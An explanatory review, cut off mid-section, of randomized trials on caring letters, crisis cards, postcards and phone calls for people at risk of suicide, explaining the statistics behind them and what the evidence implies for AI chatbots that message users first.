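# Proactive check-ins for people at risk of suicide: the trial evidence and what it means for AI systems

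## What a check-in is and how its effect is measured

A check-in is a message or call that a service initiates to someone it believes is at risk of suicide, without the person requesting it at that moment. For example, a nurse might phone a patient three weeks after a suicide attempt. Answering a call to a crisis line doesn't count, because the caller started the exchange. Researchers have studied check-ins since 1969, when the psychiatrist Jerome Motto began testing letters to former patients. Some chatbots can now do something similar, since they store information from earlier conversations and can message the user first.

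Caring contacts are brief messages of concern that a service sends on a schedule over months or years and that require nothing from the recipient. They are a type of brief contact intervention, a category that includes letters, postcards, phone calls, emails, texts and crisis cards (cards with a number to call in an emergency). A crisis card that a doctor gives a patient at discharge is hardly a check-in, since the patient has to initiate any further contact. Some reviews cover an even wider range of interventions. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) combines postcards with courses of psychotherapy of up to 12 sessions, so its averages reflect much more than the effect of messages.

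### The weeks after discharge

Many of the trials start when a person leaves a hospital or emergency department, because the danger is then near its height. *Variations in Suicide Risk and Risk Factors After Hospitalization for Depression*, which covers Finnish patients from 1996 to 2017, breaks the risk down by time since discharge:

| Time since discharge | Deaths by suicide | Deaths per 100,000 person-years |
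|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 3 | 96 | 6,062 |
| Days 4 to 7 | 80 | 3,884 |
| Days 8 to 30 | 272 | 2,474 |
| Days 31 to 90 | 381 | 1,545 |
| Days 91 to 365 | 682 | 758 |
| Second year | 465 | 478 |

A person-year is one person followed for a year, or twelve people followed for a month each. The first period amounts to about three days per patient, or a 120th of a year, so its rate means that roughly 50 in 100,000 patients, or one in 2,000, died in those days, not 6%. The rate falls more than tenfold by the second year, but the later periods are much longer, and 58% of the deaths came after day 90. A single phone call in the first week comes when the risk is highest but long before most of the deaths, which is one argument for spreading contacts over a year or more.

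Other countries show the same pattern at different levels. *Follow-Up Timing After Discharge and Suicide Risk* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that found suicide rates of 2,950 per 100,000 person-years in the first week after discharge and 2,060 in the first month. In England and Wales, according to *Early Post-Discharge Suicide in Mental Health Patients*, 826 patients died by suicide within a week of leaving psychiatric inpatient care between 1997 and 2016, 428 of them within three days. Part of the excess arises because people who are admitted are already at higher risk. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (van Gelderen, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) reports that some scholars also suspect the hospital stay itself contributes, since it can be coercive and can cut patients off from friends and family.

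Ordinary follow-up care misses many of these people. Homan and colleagues report that 35% of patients attend a follow-up appointment within a week of discharge and 55% within a month. These figures come from two older papers on psychiatric inpatients, one of them limited to people with schizophrenia on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, so neither is specific to suicide attempts. They also report that only a third of people receive outpatient treatment after an attempt. Even a prompt appointment can come too late. Van Gelderen and colleagues describe a review of suicides within seven days of discharge from inpatient care, in which half of the patients had died before a visit due that same week and another 20% had cancelled or not turned up. Much of the appeal of a letter or a call is that it needs no appointment and no effort from the patient.

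### Three decisions in one message

Every check-in contains three separate decisions: whether to send anything, what to say, and whether to involve a person.

The simplest rule is to send check-ins to everyone on a list, such as all patients a hospital discharged last month. The alternative is to send them only to the people at highest risk, but predictions of who those people are tend to be weak. Van Gelderen and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis in which 97% of patients rated as high risk would not die by suicide, and 60% of those who did would have been rated low risk. A service that contacted only its high-risk group would therefore miss most of the people who die by suicide.

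A check-in can simply express goodwill, remind the patient of an appointment, suggest ways of coping or ask how things are going. Messages are one-way if the recipient cannot reply, and two-way if a person or system reads the replies and responds. With two-way messages, somebody has to decide which replies call for escalation, which means passing the concern to a human reviewer, a contact chosen by the user, a clinician or the emergency services.

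A trial tests all three decisions together. If a hospital that patients know sends postcards with a fixed text to everyone on a discharge list, and this leads to fewer attempts, the result is evidence for that whole arrangement. A chatbot that uses the same wording but chooses its recipients from their conversations, and has nobody on duty to read the replies, copies only one part of what the trial tested.

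### What the trials count

Death by suicide is the most important outcome and the hardest to study. A suicide attempt is a nonfatal, potentially injurious act against oneself, done with some intent to die. Self-harm is broader and includes deliberate self-injury or self-poisoning, whether or not the person intended to die. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, which researchers usually score with a questionnaire. Use of care covers appointments kept, emergency visits and hospital admissions.

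Suicidal ideation, attempts and deaths often don't change together. Van Gelderen and colleagues describe a trial by Czyz and colleagues with adolescents leaving psychiatric hospital, in which adding supportive texts to a safety plan lowered the risk of suicidal behavior while daily suicidal thoughts stayed about the same. When Homan and colleagues pooled the trials, they found fewer repeat attempts but no reliable evidence that more people had entered care. A message may help somebody through one bad night without changing how often the thoughts return. A person can also feel somewhat better on average and still attempt suicide during a crisis.

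Hospital records leave out suicide attempts that weren't treated in a hospital. Questionnaires miss the people who don't return them, who may be doing worst. If a check-in persuaded more people to seek treatment after harming themselves, the recorded number of episodes would rise even if the true number had not changed. A rise in admissions can likewise mean that patients are getting worse or that they are asking for help sooner.

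### Comparing two groups

Suicide risk falls with time after discharge whether or not anyone writes, so a hospital that sent letters and saw its patients improve would learn very little about whether the letters helped. Randomization solves this problem. For example, a trial might randomly assign 500 of 1,000 discharged patients to receive postcards on top of usual care and the other 500 to receive usual care alone. The two groups would be alike on average in age, illness and everything else, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance suggests that the postcards had an effect. Usual care means whatever treatment and follow-up people would have received without the trial, and it varies a lot. A postcard has less to add where nurses already phone every patient in the first week than where nobody calls.

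Trials commonly report the difference between groups as an odds ratio. Suppose 20 of 200 people under usual care attempt suicide within a year, compared with 15 of 200 in the contacted group. The odds are 20 to 180 (0.111) and 15 to 185 (0.081), and dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.73. A value below 1 means attempts were less common in the contacted group. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks (here 0.75) when events are uncommon, but further from 1 when they are common. If the risk falls from 50% to 40%, for example, the risk ratio is 0.80 but the odds ratio is 0.67.

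A hazard ratio compares how often an event happens over time in two groups, among people who have not yet had it. If 8 in every 1,000 of these people attempt suicide each month under usual care, and 6 in every 1,000 do in the contacted group, the hazard ratio is 0.75. This method can use data from someone who moves away after five months in a trial, which a simple count at the end of the year cannot. For questionnaire scores, researchers use the standardized mean difference, which divides the gap between the group averages by the typical spread of scores. A gap of 2 points on a scale with a spread of 10 gives 0.2, a small effect.

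Each estimate carries a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. The odds ratio of 0.73 above, with 200 people in each group, has an interval from 0.36 to 1.47, which is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a sizable harm. With 2,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval runs from 0.58 to 0.91. Because this interval excludes 1, researchers would call the result statistically significant. Many of the trials that "found no difference" resemble the smaller example, and their results do not settle whether the contact helped.

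### The Zelen design

In most trials, people consent before they are randomized. This is a problem for trials of outreach, because anyone who agrees to join a study of unrequested messages has in effect requested them. In 1979 the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed randomizing people before seeking consent. *Zelen design clinical trials* (Simon, Shortreed and DeBar, 2021) explains how this works when a new service is compared with usual care. Researchers use existing records to identify and randomize everyone eligible, then contact only those assigned to the new service, who may accept or decline. The others receive their usual care and generally never learn of the trial. In a later variant, described in *The adapted Zelen was a feasible design to trial exercise*, researchers first ask everyone to join a general study, then ask those assigned to the intervention for a second consent.

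The analysis keeps people in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who decline. Suppose 500 people are assigned to receive postcards and 100 refuse. If the postcards cut attempts from 10% to 7% among the 400 who accept, and the rate stays at 10% among the 100 who refuse, the rate for the whole group will be 7.6%. The effect looks smaller, but it is the one a health service would get in practice. The design can also detect harm that a conventional trial could miss. As Simon and colleagues point out, outreach may put some people off treatment because the message upsets or offends them, and such people would seldom volunteer for a study of it.

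Randomizing people before they consent has two drawbacks. Researchers usually cannot interview the usual-care group, so they depend on hospital and death records. They also need a review board to waive the normal requirement for prior consent. Under US rules for federally funded research, the board can do so if the assignment adds no more than minimal risk, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Participants should also get further information afterwards where appropriate.

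### Why so few trials can detect a fall in deaths

Suppose that 1.0% of people under usual care die by suicide during a trial, and that check-ins would reduce this to 0.7%. That would be a remarkable achievement for a few letters. Researchers normally want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it is not. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

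n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.010 × 0.990 + 0.007 × 0.993] ÷ (0.010 − 0.007)² ≈ 14,700

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The expression in square brackets represents the random variation in the two groups. The divisor is the square of the difference, so detecting a small difference takes a large trial. With 14,700 people in each group, the researchers would expect 147 deaths in one and 103 in the other. With 500 in each, they would expect five deaths against three or four, and would detect the benefit less than one time in ten.

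In the 36 trials that Homan and colleagues gathered, no group had more than 945 people, and the trials had 9,552 people in total. A death rate of 1% is on the high side. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* counts 771 suicides within a year of discharge among 195,349 US veterans, or about 0.4%. At that rate, a trial would need about 37,000 people in each group to detect the same proportional fall.

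Attempts are far more common than deaths. Detecting a fall from 15% to 10.5%, again a 30% reduction, takes about 860 people in each group, which a few hospitals can recruit. So most researchers measure attempts or self-harm and hope that deaths fall too. That hope is reasonable, but finding fewer attempts doesn't show that the check-ins saved lives.

### From hospital lists to chatbots

A hospital that sends postcards may know little about a recipient's present state except that they were recently a patient, while a chatbot may have months of conversation to go on. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied that share to 900 million users and got over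 1.35 million people a week. The user count matches OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, from February 2026. The share dates from October 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer one, so NPR's estimate assumes that the share has not changed.

The company warned that its figure might change significantly as its methods improved, and that detecting something so rare means accepting false alarms. Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake, so only about one flag in eight would be right. During a conversation, a mistaken flag may only mean that the user sees a hotline number they don't need. If the system writes first, the same mistake means that someone who was not thinking about suicide gets an unexpected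 message about it.

Failing to notice that someone is at risk can be far worse. NPR's article is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, but her therapist did not know of them, and her parents and best friend did not know how bad things were. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to reach a human trained to assess suicide risk.

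Trials would need to test whether a message the next day helps people in that position, and the existing trials recruited mainly through hospitals, after a known attempt or admission. OpenAI's estimate does not include how many of the users it counts later attempt suicide. Without that number, nobody can use a percentage from a postcard trial to calculate how many of the 1.35 million a check-in would protect.

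## Letters to patients who had refused care, 1969 to 2001

The first trial of check-ins began in San Francisco in 1969, and few trials since have used death by suicide as their main outcome. Jerome Motto wanted to reach people who had left a psychiatric hospital and then turned down further treatment. His team sent about half of them short, friendly letters for five years, sent the rest nothing, and counted the deaths in both groups. The trial's very strong reputation rests on a difference of about seven deaths. *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, by Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, calls Motto's approach one of the few shown to prevent suicide deaths, and *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2019), a clinical review, credits the letters with reducing them.

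### Where the idea came from

The journalist Jason Cherkis, who profiled Motto for HuffPost in 2018, traces the trial to letters Motto received during the Second World War, when he was an officer in a US Army truck company in Europe. They came from Marilyn Ryan, whom he had gone out with about six times while training in Arkansas. She wrote about the weather, her day and the songs on the hit parade, and she kept writing whether or not he answered. Motto grew attached to the letters and tried to work out why. He told his sister that anyone who wrote so consistently must be sincerely interested.

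In 1965, Jerome Motto, by then a psychiatrist, came across the papers of Hellmuth Kaiser, a German psychoanalyst who argued that a sense of connection could help even the most disturbed patients. The US National Institute of Mental Health gave Motto a grant in 1968, according to *Jerome Motto Obituary* (2015), and he described his method in *Contact as a Suicide Prevention Influence* (1971). Motto and the statistician Alan Bostrom gave the fullest account in *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (2001).

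The researchers had three hypotheses. The first was that regular, long-term contact with someone who cares about them should make suicidal people feel less isolated. The second was that the other person must start the contact and demand nothing. The third was that such contact should prevent suicides among people who refuse the usual kinds of help. The second hypothesis rules out much ordinary follow-up, such as a letter urging these patients to book an appointment, which would have repeated an offer they had already declined.

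### The patients

Between 1969 and 1974, the team identified 3,005 people whom nine psychiatric inpatient facilities had admitted because they were depressed or suicidal. A researcher interviewed each of them for two to four hours. Thirty days after discharge, the team asked whether they had started treatment and kept it up. The answers divided them as follows:

- 1,939 people were in treatment.
- 843 had declined it or dropped out. The team randomly assigned 389 of them to receive letters and 454 to receive no further contact.
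- 223 had died within the 30 days, could not be found, or had not answered three inquiries.

Because of the 30-day wait, the letters missed the first weeks after discharge, when the risk is highest. The trial therefore did not test what a message in the first week might do. HuffPost reports that in the trial's first year and a half, 16 patients died by suicide before they could enter it.

The people who refused care were also at lower risk than the other patients. Over five years, 4.6% of those who refused care and got no letters died by suicide, compared with 6.2% of those in treatment and 15.7% of the 223 in the last group. These differences don't mean treatment did harm. Motto and Bostrom suspected that people with more severe or long-standing illness had less choice about accepting treatment.

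### Twenty-four letters

Patients in the contact group were due a letter every month for four months, every two months for the next eight months, and every three months for four more years, which makes eight letters in the first year and 24 in all. Each was a couple of sentences long. In the example that Motto and Bostrom print, the writers mention the person's stay in the hospital, say they hope things are going well, and add that they would be glad to get a note if the person wished to send one. The letter contains no advice, no questionnaire and no mention of suicide.

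Each patient's letters came from the researcher who had interviewed them in the hospital. Chrisula Asimos, one of the researchers, told the documentary news organization Retro Report that each researcher had built a relationship with the patient before any letter went out. Secretaries typed every letter individually and varied the wording. If a patient wrote back, the next letter included a reply.

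Each letter came with a self-addressed envelope, deliberately left unstamped. HuffPost quotes Motto as explaining that some patients were so sensitive that they would have felt pressure not to waste a stamp.

About a quarter of the contact group wrote back with thanks or other positive comments. Others sent a brief "I'm fine," and the letters kept coming. One man who had brushed the team off in this way sent five typed pages 18 months later, which began, "You are the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered," and concluded that the interest must be sincere. Eleven people, or 3% of the group, asked for the letters to stop, and the team stopped them. (The patients had consented orally to take part, but the published description of that consent does not mention letters.)

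The letters contained no requests, but people read the patients' replies and could act on them. Some patients wrote back asking for help. One wanted a prescription, another needed a home for a cat, and in 1973 a woman asked for someone to call at any hour because she feared a breakdown. Some patients were embarrassed to go back to services they had refused, and the person who had been writing to them could help them return.

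### Deaths in each group

About once a year, the researchers drove to Sacramento and looked up every participant in the state's death records. They also used coroners' records, death certificates, clinical sources and information from families. Motto first published the results in 1976, in a journal with a circulation of about 1,000, and few people took notice. The 2001 paper extended the follow-up to 15 years:

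| Year after discharge | Suicides, letters (389 people) | Cumulative share | Suicides, no letters (454 people) | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0% | 10 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.8% | 6 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.3% | 3 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.8% | 2 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 4 | 3.9% | 0 | 4.6% |
| 6 to 10 | 4 | 4.9% | 4 | 5.5% |
| 11 to 15 | 6 | 6.4% | 1 | 5.7% |

After two years, 7 people in the contact group and 16 in the no-contact group had died by suicide. The risk was about half as high in the contact group, an absolute difference of 1.7 percentage points. If the letters caused that difference, this inexpensive intervention prevented one suicide within two years for every 58 people the team wrote to.

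A difference of seven deaths can easily arise by chance. The two-year counts give an odds ratio of 0.50 with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 1.23, which is compatible with anything from a very large benefit to a small harm. If two more people had died in the contact group and two fewer in the other, the rates would have been 2.3% and 3.1%, and the trial would probably have received much less attention.

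Motto and Bostrom reported a significant difference for the first two years (p = 0.043), using a survival test, which takes account of when each death happened. If the letters had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. But the test was one-tailed, so it counted only chance results that favored the letters. The more usual two-tailed test also counts results in the other direction, which would roughly double the p-value to 0.086, above the conventional limit of 0.05. A one-tailed test is easier to defend when harm is out of the question, but an unwanted letter from a psychiatric hospital could upset somebody. The same test over the full five years found no significant difference, and Motto and Bostrom do not say whether they chose the two-year cutoff in advance.

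The trial was also so small that researchers would detect a true fall from 3.5% to 1.8% only about one time in three. Striking results from small trials tend to exaggerate the real effect, because a smaller difference would not have stood out.

### How the gap closed

The difference was widest around the third year and then shrank. By the 14th year, the contact group had a slightly higher cumulative rate. Motto and Bostrom concluded that the protection weakened as the letters became less frequent and disappeared after they stopped. They saw a similar pattern in other programs for psychiatric patients, where the gains had faded within months of the program ending.

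This explanation is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it. Everyone in the contact group had the same schedule, so the letters became less frequent as time passed since the patients' hospital stay. To separate the effect of fewer letters from the effect of time, the team would have had to randomly assign some patients to keep getting monthly letters. Much of the narrowing between the groups also happened before the letters ended. In the fifth year, when a letter was still due every three months, four people in the contact group died by suicide and nobody in the other group did.

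From the third year to the 15th there were 18 suicides in the contact group and 10 in the larger no-contact group. Statistically, this reversal is at least as strong as the early benefit. It may well be due to chance, but if so, the early benefit may be too. If both are real, the letters may have postponed some deaths without preventing them. That would still be worth a lot, because the yearly gaps in the table add up to roughly 11 extra years of life for every 100 people contacted. Ending the letters may also have done harm, though the deaths in the fifth year came too early to be explained that way.

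### Reasons for doubt and for confidence

Randomization should have made the two groups alike, but Motto and Bostrom do not describe how they did it. If each patient had an even chance of joining either group, a split as uneven as 389 to 454 would occur less than 3% of the time. The team may not have aimed for equal groups. A more worrying possibility is that they dropped patients they could never reach, which they would have done only in the contact group. They counted as that group all patients "who were contacted at all," and knew that at least two letters had reached each of them. Patients who could not be reached may well be at high risk, as the many deaths among the 223 untraced or unresponsive patients suggest, although that figure includes people who died in the first month. Removing unreachable patients from the contact group would make the letters look more effective than they were.

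Other features of the trial probably biased the results against the letters. Many patients moved repeatedly, and they stayed in the contact group even if only two letters had reached them. Staff may also have been more likely to hear about a death outside California if they had been corresponding with the patient.

Even if the effect was real, it may not carry over to other settings. All the patients came from one city in the early 1970s, and all had refused treatment or left it within a month. The comparison group had almost no contact after the hospital interview. Britton, Berrouiguet and colleagues (2022), in *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care*, note that later trials of caring contacts, pooled with this one, show no overall reduction in suicide. They suggest that if the method works, it probably works best for people like Motto's patients.

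There are still good reasons to take the trial seriously. It counted deaths, largely from public records, which avoided the gaps in questionnaires and hospital data. Deaths from other causes were about equally common in the two groups (4.9% and 4.6% after five years), so it is unlikely that many suicides in the contact group were recorded as accidents. The researchers had a theory that predicted fewer suicides in the contact group, and the largest difference appeared in the year with the most letters. The trial also followed people for 15 years, far longer than most others in this field.

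The theory remains untested because the researchers did not measure whether patients felt more connected, and the grateful replies came from a minority who chose to write. The letters may instead have worked by giving people an easy way back into treatment, but the researchers did not report how many in each group returned to care. *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations* (Milner, Spittal and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 papers on letters, cards and calls. Nine suggested that the contact worked as social support and eight that it taught people where to find help, but few of the trials had measured either.

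### What an AI message would have to share with the letters

Motto's result is evidence about messages from an AI system only if those messages resemble his letters in more than wording. His patients heard from someone who had sat with them for hours during a hospital stay and who wrote on behalf of a team that could help them get treatment. A chatbot's messages usually don't follow any such care. A much closer match would be a hospital using an AI system to write to its own former patients, with staff reading the replies.

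The message would also have to contain no request. Motto worried that a postage stamp put too much pressure on patients to respond, and a phone notification that opens a chat window is a stronger prompt than a stamp. Frequency matters too. Eight letters in the first year and four a year after that are far fewer than the daily or weekly messages an app can send at almost no cost. The man who wrote five pages took the team's persistence as proof of sincerity, but a recipient may not draw the same conclusion from a company's automated message.

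The letters went to people who had refused care and continued for five years, whether or not they replied. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be people who have stopped using the app. The company would have to write to them a few times a year, for years, without trying to persuade them to return.

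## Crisis cards, postcards and phone calls, 1993 to 2018

Motto wrote to people who had refused treatment, and he counted deaths. From the 1990s, other researchers offered cheaper kinds of contact to almost everyone a hospital had treated for self-harm, and most of them counted repeat episodes. Their results differed. Australian patients assigned to receive postcards had about half as many repeat episodes as the comparison group. Nearly identical postcards in New Zealand made no clear difference, and a pilot trial in Manchester found more repeat episodes among the people it contacted.

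### Crisis cards

A crisis card relies on the patient to make contact. In *Secondary Prevention of Non-Fatal Deliberate Self-Harm* (1993), Morgan and Jones gave British patients who had harmed themselves for the first time a card offering quick access to on-call trainee psychiatrists. After a year, the group with cards had significantly fewer episodes of self-harm or serious threats of it, and made much less use of medical and psychiatric services. The trial had only 212 patients, and the result depends on counting threats together with acts. Milner and colleagues list the fall in self-harm alone as not significant.

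A second British trial gave adolescents aged 12 to 16 a card they could use to return to a children's ward whenever they felt suicidal. *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents* reports that 6.4% of those with a card repeated self-harm within a year, compared with 12.1% of the others. The trial had 105 participants and the odds ratio of 0.50 had an interval from 0.12 to 2.04, so it gave only weak evidence on whether the cards reduced repeat self-harm.

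Evans, Morgan and colleagues (1999) then ran a much larger trial, with 827 patients admitted to hospital after self-harm between 1994 and 1996. They gave 417 of them a card offering telephone advice from an on-call psychiatrist, day or night, for up to six months. At six months the card had no overall effect, though patients with no earlier self-harm seemed to do somewhat better with it. By 12 months that apparent benefit had faded, and 21.6% of the card group had harmed themselves again, compared with 18.8% of the group without cards.

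The result was more worrying among patients who had harmed themselves before. Within a year, 60 of those with a card (30.9%) harmed themselves again, compared with 45 of those without one (22.5%). The odds ratio was 1.54 (confidence interval 0.98 to 2.42), which is compatible with no effect or with more than double the odds. A test of whether the card's effect differed between patients with and without earlier self-harm gave p = 0.12, so that difference may be due to chance.

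Seventy people phoned, most of them only once. Within the card group, the odds of repeating self-harm were about five times as high among callers as among non-callers. The simplest explanation is that people called because they were already suicidal. The researchers also considered that the calls may have left some people feeling rejected, since the doctors who answered were junior and had no special crisis training. A correspondent in the journal suggested that extra attention after self-harm might encourage some patients to repeat it. The trial cannot separate these possibilities, because it did not randomly assign people to call.

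A chatbot that displays a hotline number does roughly what the card did. This trial gives no reason to expect that a number alone will reduce self-harm, and the effect may depend heavily on who answers.

### Eight postcards from Newcastle

Carter, Clover and colleagues adapted Motto's letters for a general hospital service in Newcastle, Australia, in *Postcards from the EDge project* (2005). Their 772 patients had all come in after self-poisoning between 1998 and 2001. The researchers assigned 378 to receive eight postcards over a year, monthly at first and then every two months, each in a sealed envelope. Every card had the same text, which said "we hope things are going well for you" and invited the patient to drop the team a note. *ALGOS*, the protocol of a later French trial, reprints the text.

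The trial used a Zelen design, and 76 people declined the postcards but stayed in the analysis. Because of clerical errors, 20 people in the comparison group received postcards. Both problems would make any real effect look smaller.

Over the year, 57 people in the postcard group (15.1%) came back to hospital after poisoning themselves again, compared with 68 of 394 under usual care (17.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the postcard group had far fewer episodes in total, 101 compared with 192. The incidence rate ratio, which is the number of episodes per person in the postcard group divided by the number under usual care, was 0.55, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.87.

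Two imaginary groups of ten people show how this can happen:

| | Never repeat | Repeat once | Repeat more often | People repeating | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 7 | 2 | 1 person, 8 times | 3 | 10 |
| Postcards | 7 | 2 | 1 person, twice | 3 | 4 |

In both groups 30% of people repeat, but the postcard group has 60% fewer episodes. If the postcards caused this, they helped one person enormously and nobody else. But suppose the person with eight episodes and the person with two would have had the same number in either group. If they had been randomly assigned the other way round, the postcards would have appeared to multiply episodes by two and a half. The number of people who repeat is much less sensitive to which group one person is assigned to.

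The Newcastle figures closely resemble this example. Eighteen women in the usual-care group repeated three or more times and accounted for 125 episodes, while six such women in the postcard group accounted for 31. The whole gap comes from those 24 women, because everyone else had 67 episodes under usual care and 70 with postcards. Carter and colleagues used a model that allows for some people repeating far more than others, so their interval already includes some of this uncertainty. They were surprised that the benefit appeared among women who repeat often, whom they had expected to respond least to a postcard.

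The number of episodes still matters because each one can injure or kill. Repeat admissions took up 129 hospital bed days in the postcard group and 239 in the control group, and the postcards cost less than 15 Australian dollars per person. The gap in episodes remained after five years, with an incidence rate ratio of 0.54, while 24.9% of the postcard group and 27.2% of the control group had repeated. The postcards could have had a lasting effect, but the gap would also have persisted if the same small group of women had kept repeating, so the later results do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

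### The same postcard in Christchurch

Researchers in Christchurch, New Zealand, sent postcards with almost the same wording to patients of a psychiatric emergency service, six times over a year. They planned to recruit 700 people. After eight months they checked the results and found 14.4 return visits for self-harm per 100 people in the postcard group, compared with 33.3 in the control group. The difference looked decisive, and hospital staff had been reluctant to recruit patients, so the researchers stopped recruiting at 327.

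The early figures turned out to cover only the psychiatric service, which left out many other repeat visits to the hospital's main emergency department. The groups had also been unequal from the start. In the year before the trial, people in the postcard group had averaged 0.31 hospital visits for self-harm, compared with 0.61 in the comparison group.

The postcard group still had fewer visits in total, with 56.9 per 100 people compared with 78.2 in the control group. After adjustment for earlier visits, the postcard group had slightly more, with 71.1 compared with 66.4 (adjusted incidence rate ratio 1.07, interval 0.80 to 1.43). About 27% of people in each group came back.

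Critics pointed out that the adjustment was unplanned and that the trial was less than half its intended size. The Christchurch team had already argued in their paper that a larger sample would be unlikely to show more than a modest benefit. That claim is a little too strong, because the interval for the adjusted odds ratio for the share of people repeating runs from 0.58 to 1.62, which includes a benefit that any hospital would want.

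The Christchurch result also casts doubt on the Newcastle result. The two Christchurch groups had fairly similar shares of people with any earlier visit (15.8% and 19.4%). The imbalance showed up only in the average number of earlier visits, because a few people had come in very often. The 2005 Newcastle paper reports that 17% of each group had an earlier admission and that the median number was zero in both. Neither figure would show whether the usual-care group had a few more frequent repeaters. The Newcastle usual-care group did include more women (74% against 62%), but that can't explain the result, since the incidence rate ratio among women alone was 0.54.

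### Greeting cards in Tehran

The largest postcard trial took place at a hospital in Tehran that specializes in poisoning. In 2006, researchers there randomly assigned 2,300 people over 12 who had poisoned themselves. They replaced the postcard with a greeting card, usually decorated with flowers, and wrote a different message for each of the eight mailings, including advice and encouragement. They sent a ninth card for the patient's birthday. The first mailing included a stamped envelope, which Motto had deliberately avoided.

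After a year, a psychologist interviewed 2,113 of the participants, nearly all by phone. Of those sent cards, 29.0% reported suicidal thoughts during the year, compared with 41.7% of the others, and 3.0% reported a suicide attempt, compared with 5.1%. Only seven people reported more than one attempt, so people who made repeated attempts cannot account for the difference. The cards had no clear effect on self-injury.

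This is the best result for postcards, but it relies on what people told an interviewer who knew which group they were in. When the researchers checked attempts treated at the same hospital, they found nine people in the card group and seven in the other. The entire benefit was therefore in attempts with no record at that hospital. The cards may have prevented milder attempts, or people who had received a year of kind messages may have been less willing to tell the hospital about an attempt. The researchers also could not interview 187 people. A small change in how many of them had attempted suicide would make the difference in attempts nonsignificant, although the fall in suicidal thoughts would hold under almost any assumption.

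Official records listed nine deaths, seven of them in the card group. If the cards had no effect on deaths, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time. The split is therefore weak evidence of harm, and it doesn't support the idea that the cards saved lives.

The trial also measured the work created by replies. Cards sent to 1,150 people drew 113 letters and 204 phone calls over the year, and a psychiatrist saw some of the patients who asked for help. Twenty-six people asked to stop receiving cards. The replies averaged about one a day, which a hospital can handle. At the same response rate, a service with a million recipients would receive about 750 a day, some of them urgent.

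### Phone calls and the WHO trial

A phone call lets the caller hear how someone is doing and change their care if needed. *Effect of telephone contact on further suicide attempts* (2006) describes a trial at 13 emergency departments in northern France with 605 people who had poisoned themselves. Staff aimed to phone 147 people after one month and 146 after three months, to see whether the recommended treatment was working and adjust it if not. The other 312 received usual care, usually a referral back to their family doctor.

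The main analysis counted together people who attempted suicide again, people who died by suicide and people the researchers could no longer trace. After 13 months, they made up 23% of the group assigned a call at one month, 25% of the group assigned a call at three months and 30% of the group given usual care. None of these differences was significant, and the trial gives no reason to prefer a call at one month over one at three months.

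The paper's more hopeful conclusion is based on the people who took the call at one month. Among them, 12% reported another attempt, compared with 22% of the usual-care group. This is no longer a fair comparison, because people who answer the phone may differ from those who don't. In the later French trial, staff reached only 155 of the 230 people they tried to call. Of those they did not reach, 37% had an alcohol disorder, compared with 22% of those they reached.

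The World Health Organization organized the one trial in this group that was designed to measure deaths. *Effectiveness of brief intervention and contact for suicide attempters* (Fleischmann, Bertolote and colleagues, 2008) covers 1,867 people who had attempted suicide in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China. The contacted group had a one-hour information session near the time of discharge, followed by nine phone calls or visits over 18 months, five of them in the first 11 weeks. Someone with clinical experience, such as a doctor, nurse or psychologist, made each contact and referred people for more help where it existed. Usual care generally meant treating the physical injury and sending the patient home.

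After 18 months, 2 of 872 people in the contacted group had died by suicide (0.2%), compared with 18 of 827 under usual care (2.2%). No other trial described here found so large an effect on deaths.

The researchers lost track of 118 people under usual care and 50 in the contacted group. That alone is unlikely to explain the result. Even if none of the 118 had died by suicide, six of the 50 would have to have done so for the difference to lose statistical significance. Another weakness is that the causes of death were reported mostly by relatives, in places where suicide carries a heavy stigma. Nine people in the contacted group died from other causes, compared with four under usual care. Even if relatives had disguised five suicides in the contacted group and none under usual care, there would still be 7 suicides against 18.

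Repeat attempts in the same trial did not show the same pattern as deaths. Milner and colleagues report that attempts were more common in the contacted group at three sites and less common at two. Part of the reason may be that staff asked the contacted group about new attempts at every call or visit, but asked the others only once, after 18 months, by which time people may forget or leave out some attempts. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about using attempts as a stand-in for deaths.

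An AI system that sends nine kind messages would leave out the hour of conversation, the clinician and the referral.

### Combining the methods in Manchester and France

Researchers in Manchester combined these kinds of contact in a trial. In 2010 and 2011 they recruited 66 people from two emergency departments and assigned half to receive a leaflet listing sources of help, two phone calls within two weeks and six letters over a year. Over the next 12 months, 34.4% of the contacted group (about 11 people) returned to hospital after self-harm, compared with 12.5% of the others (about 4). The contacted group had 41 episodes and the other group had 7.

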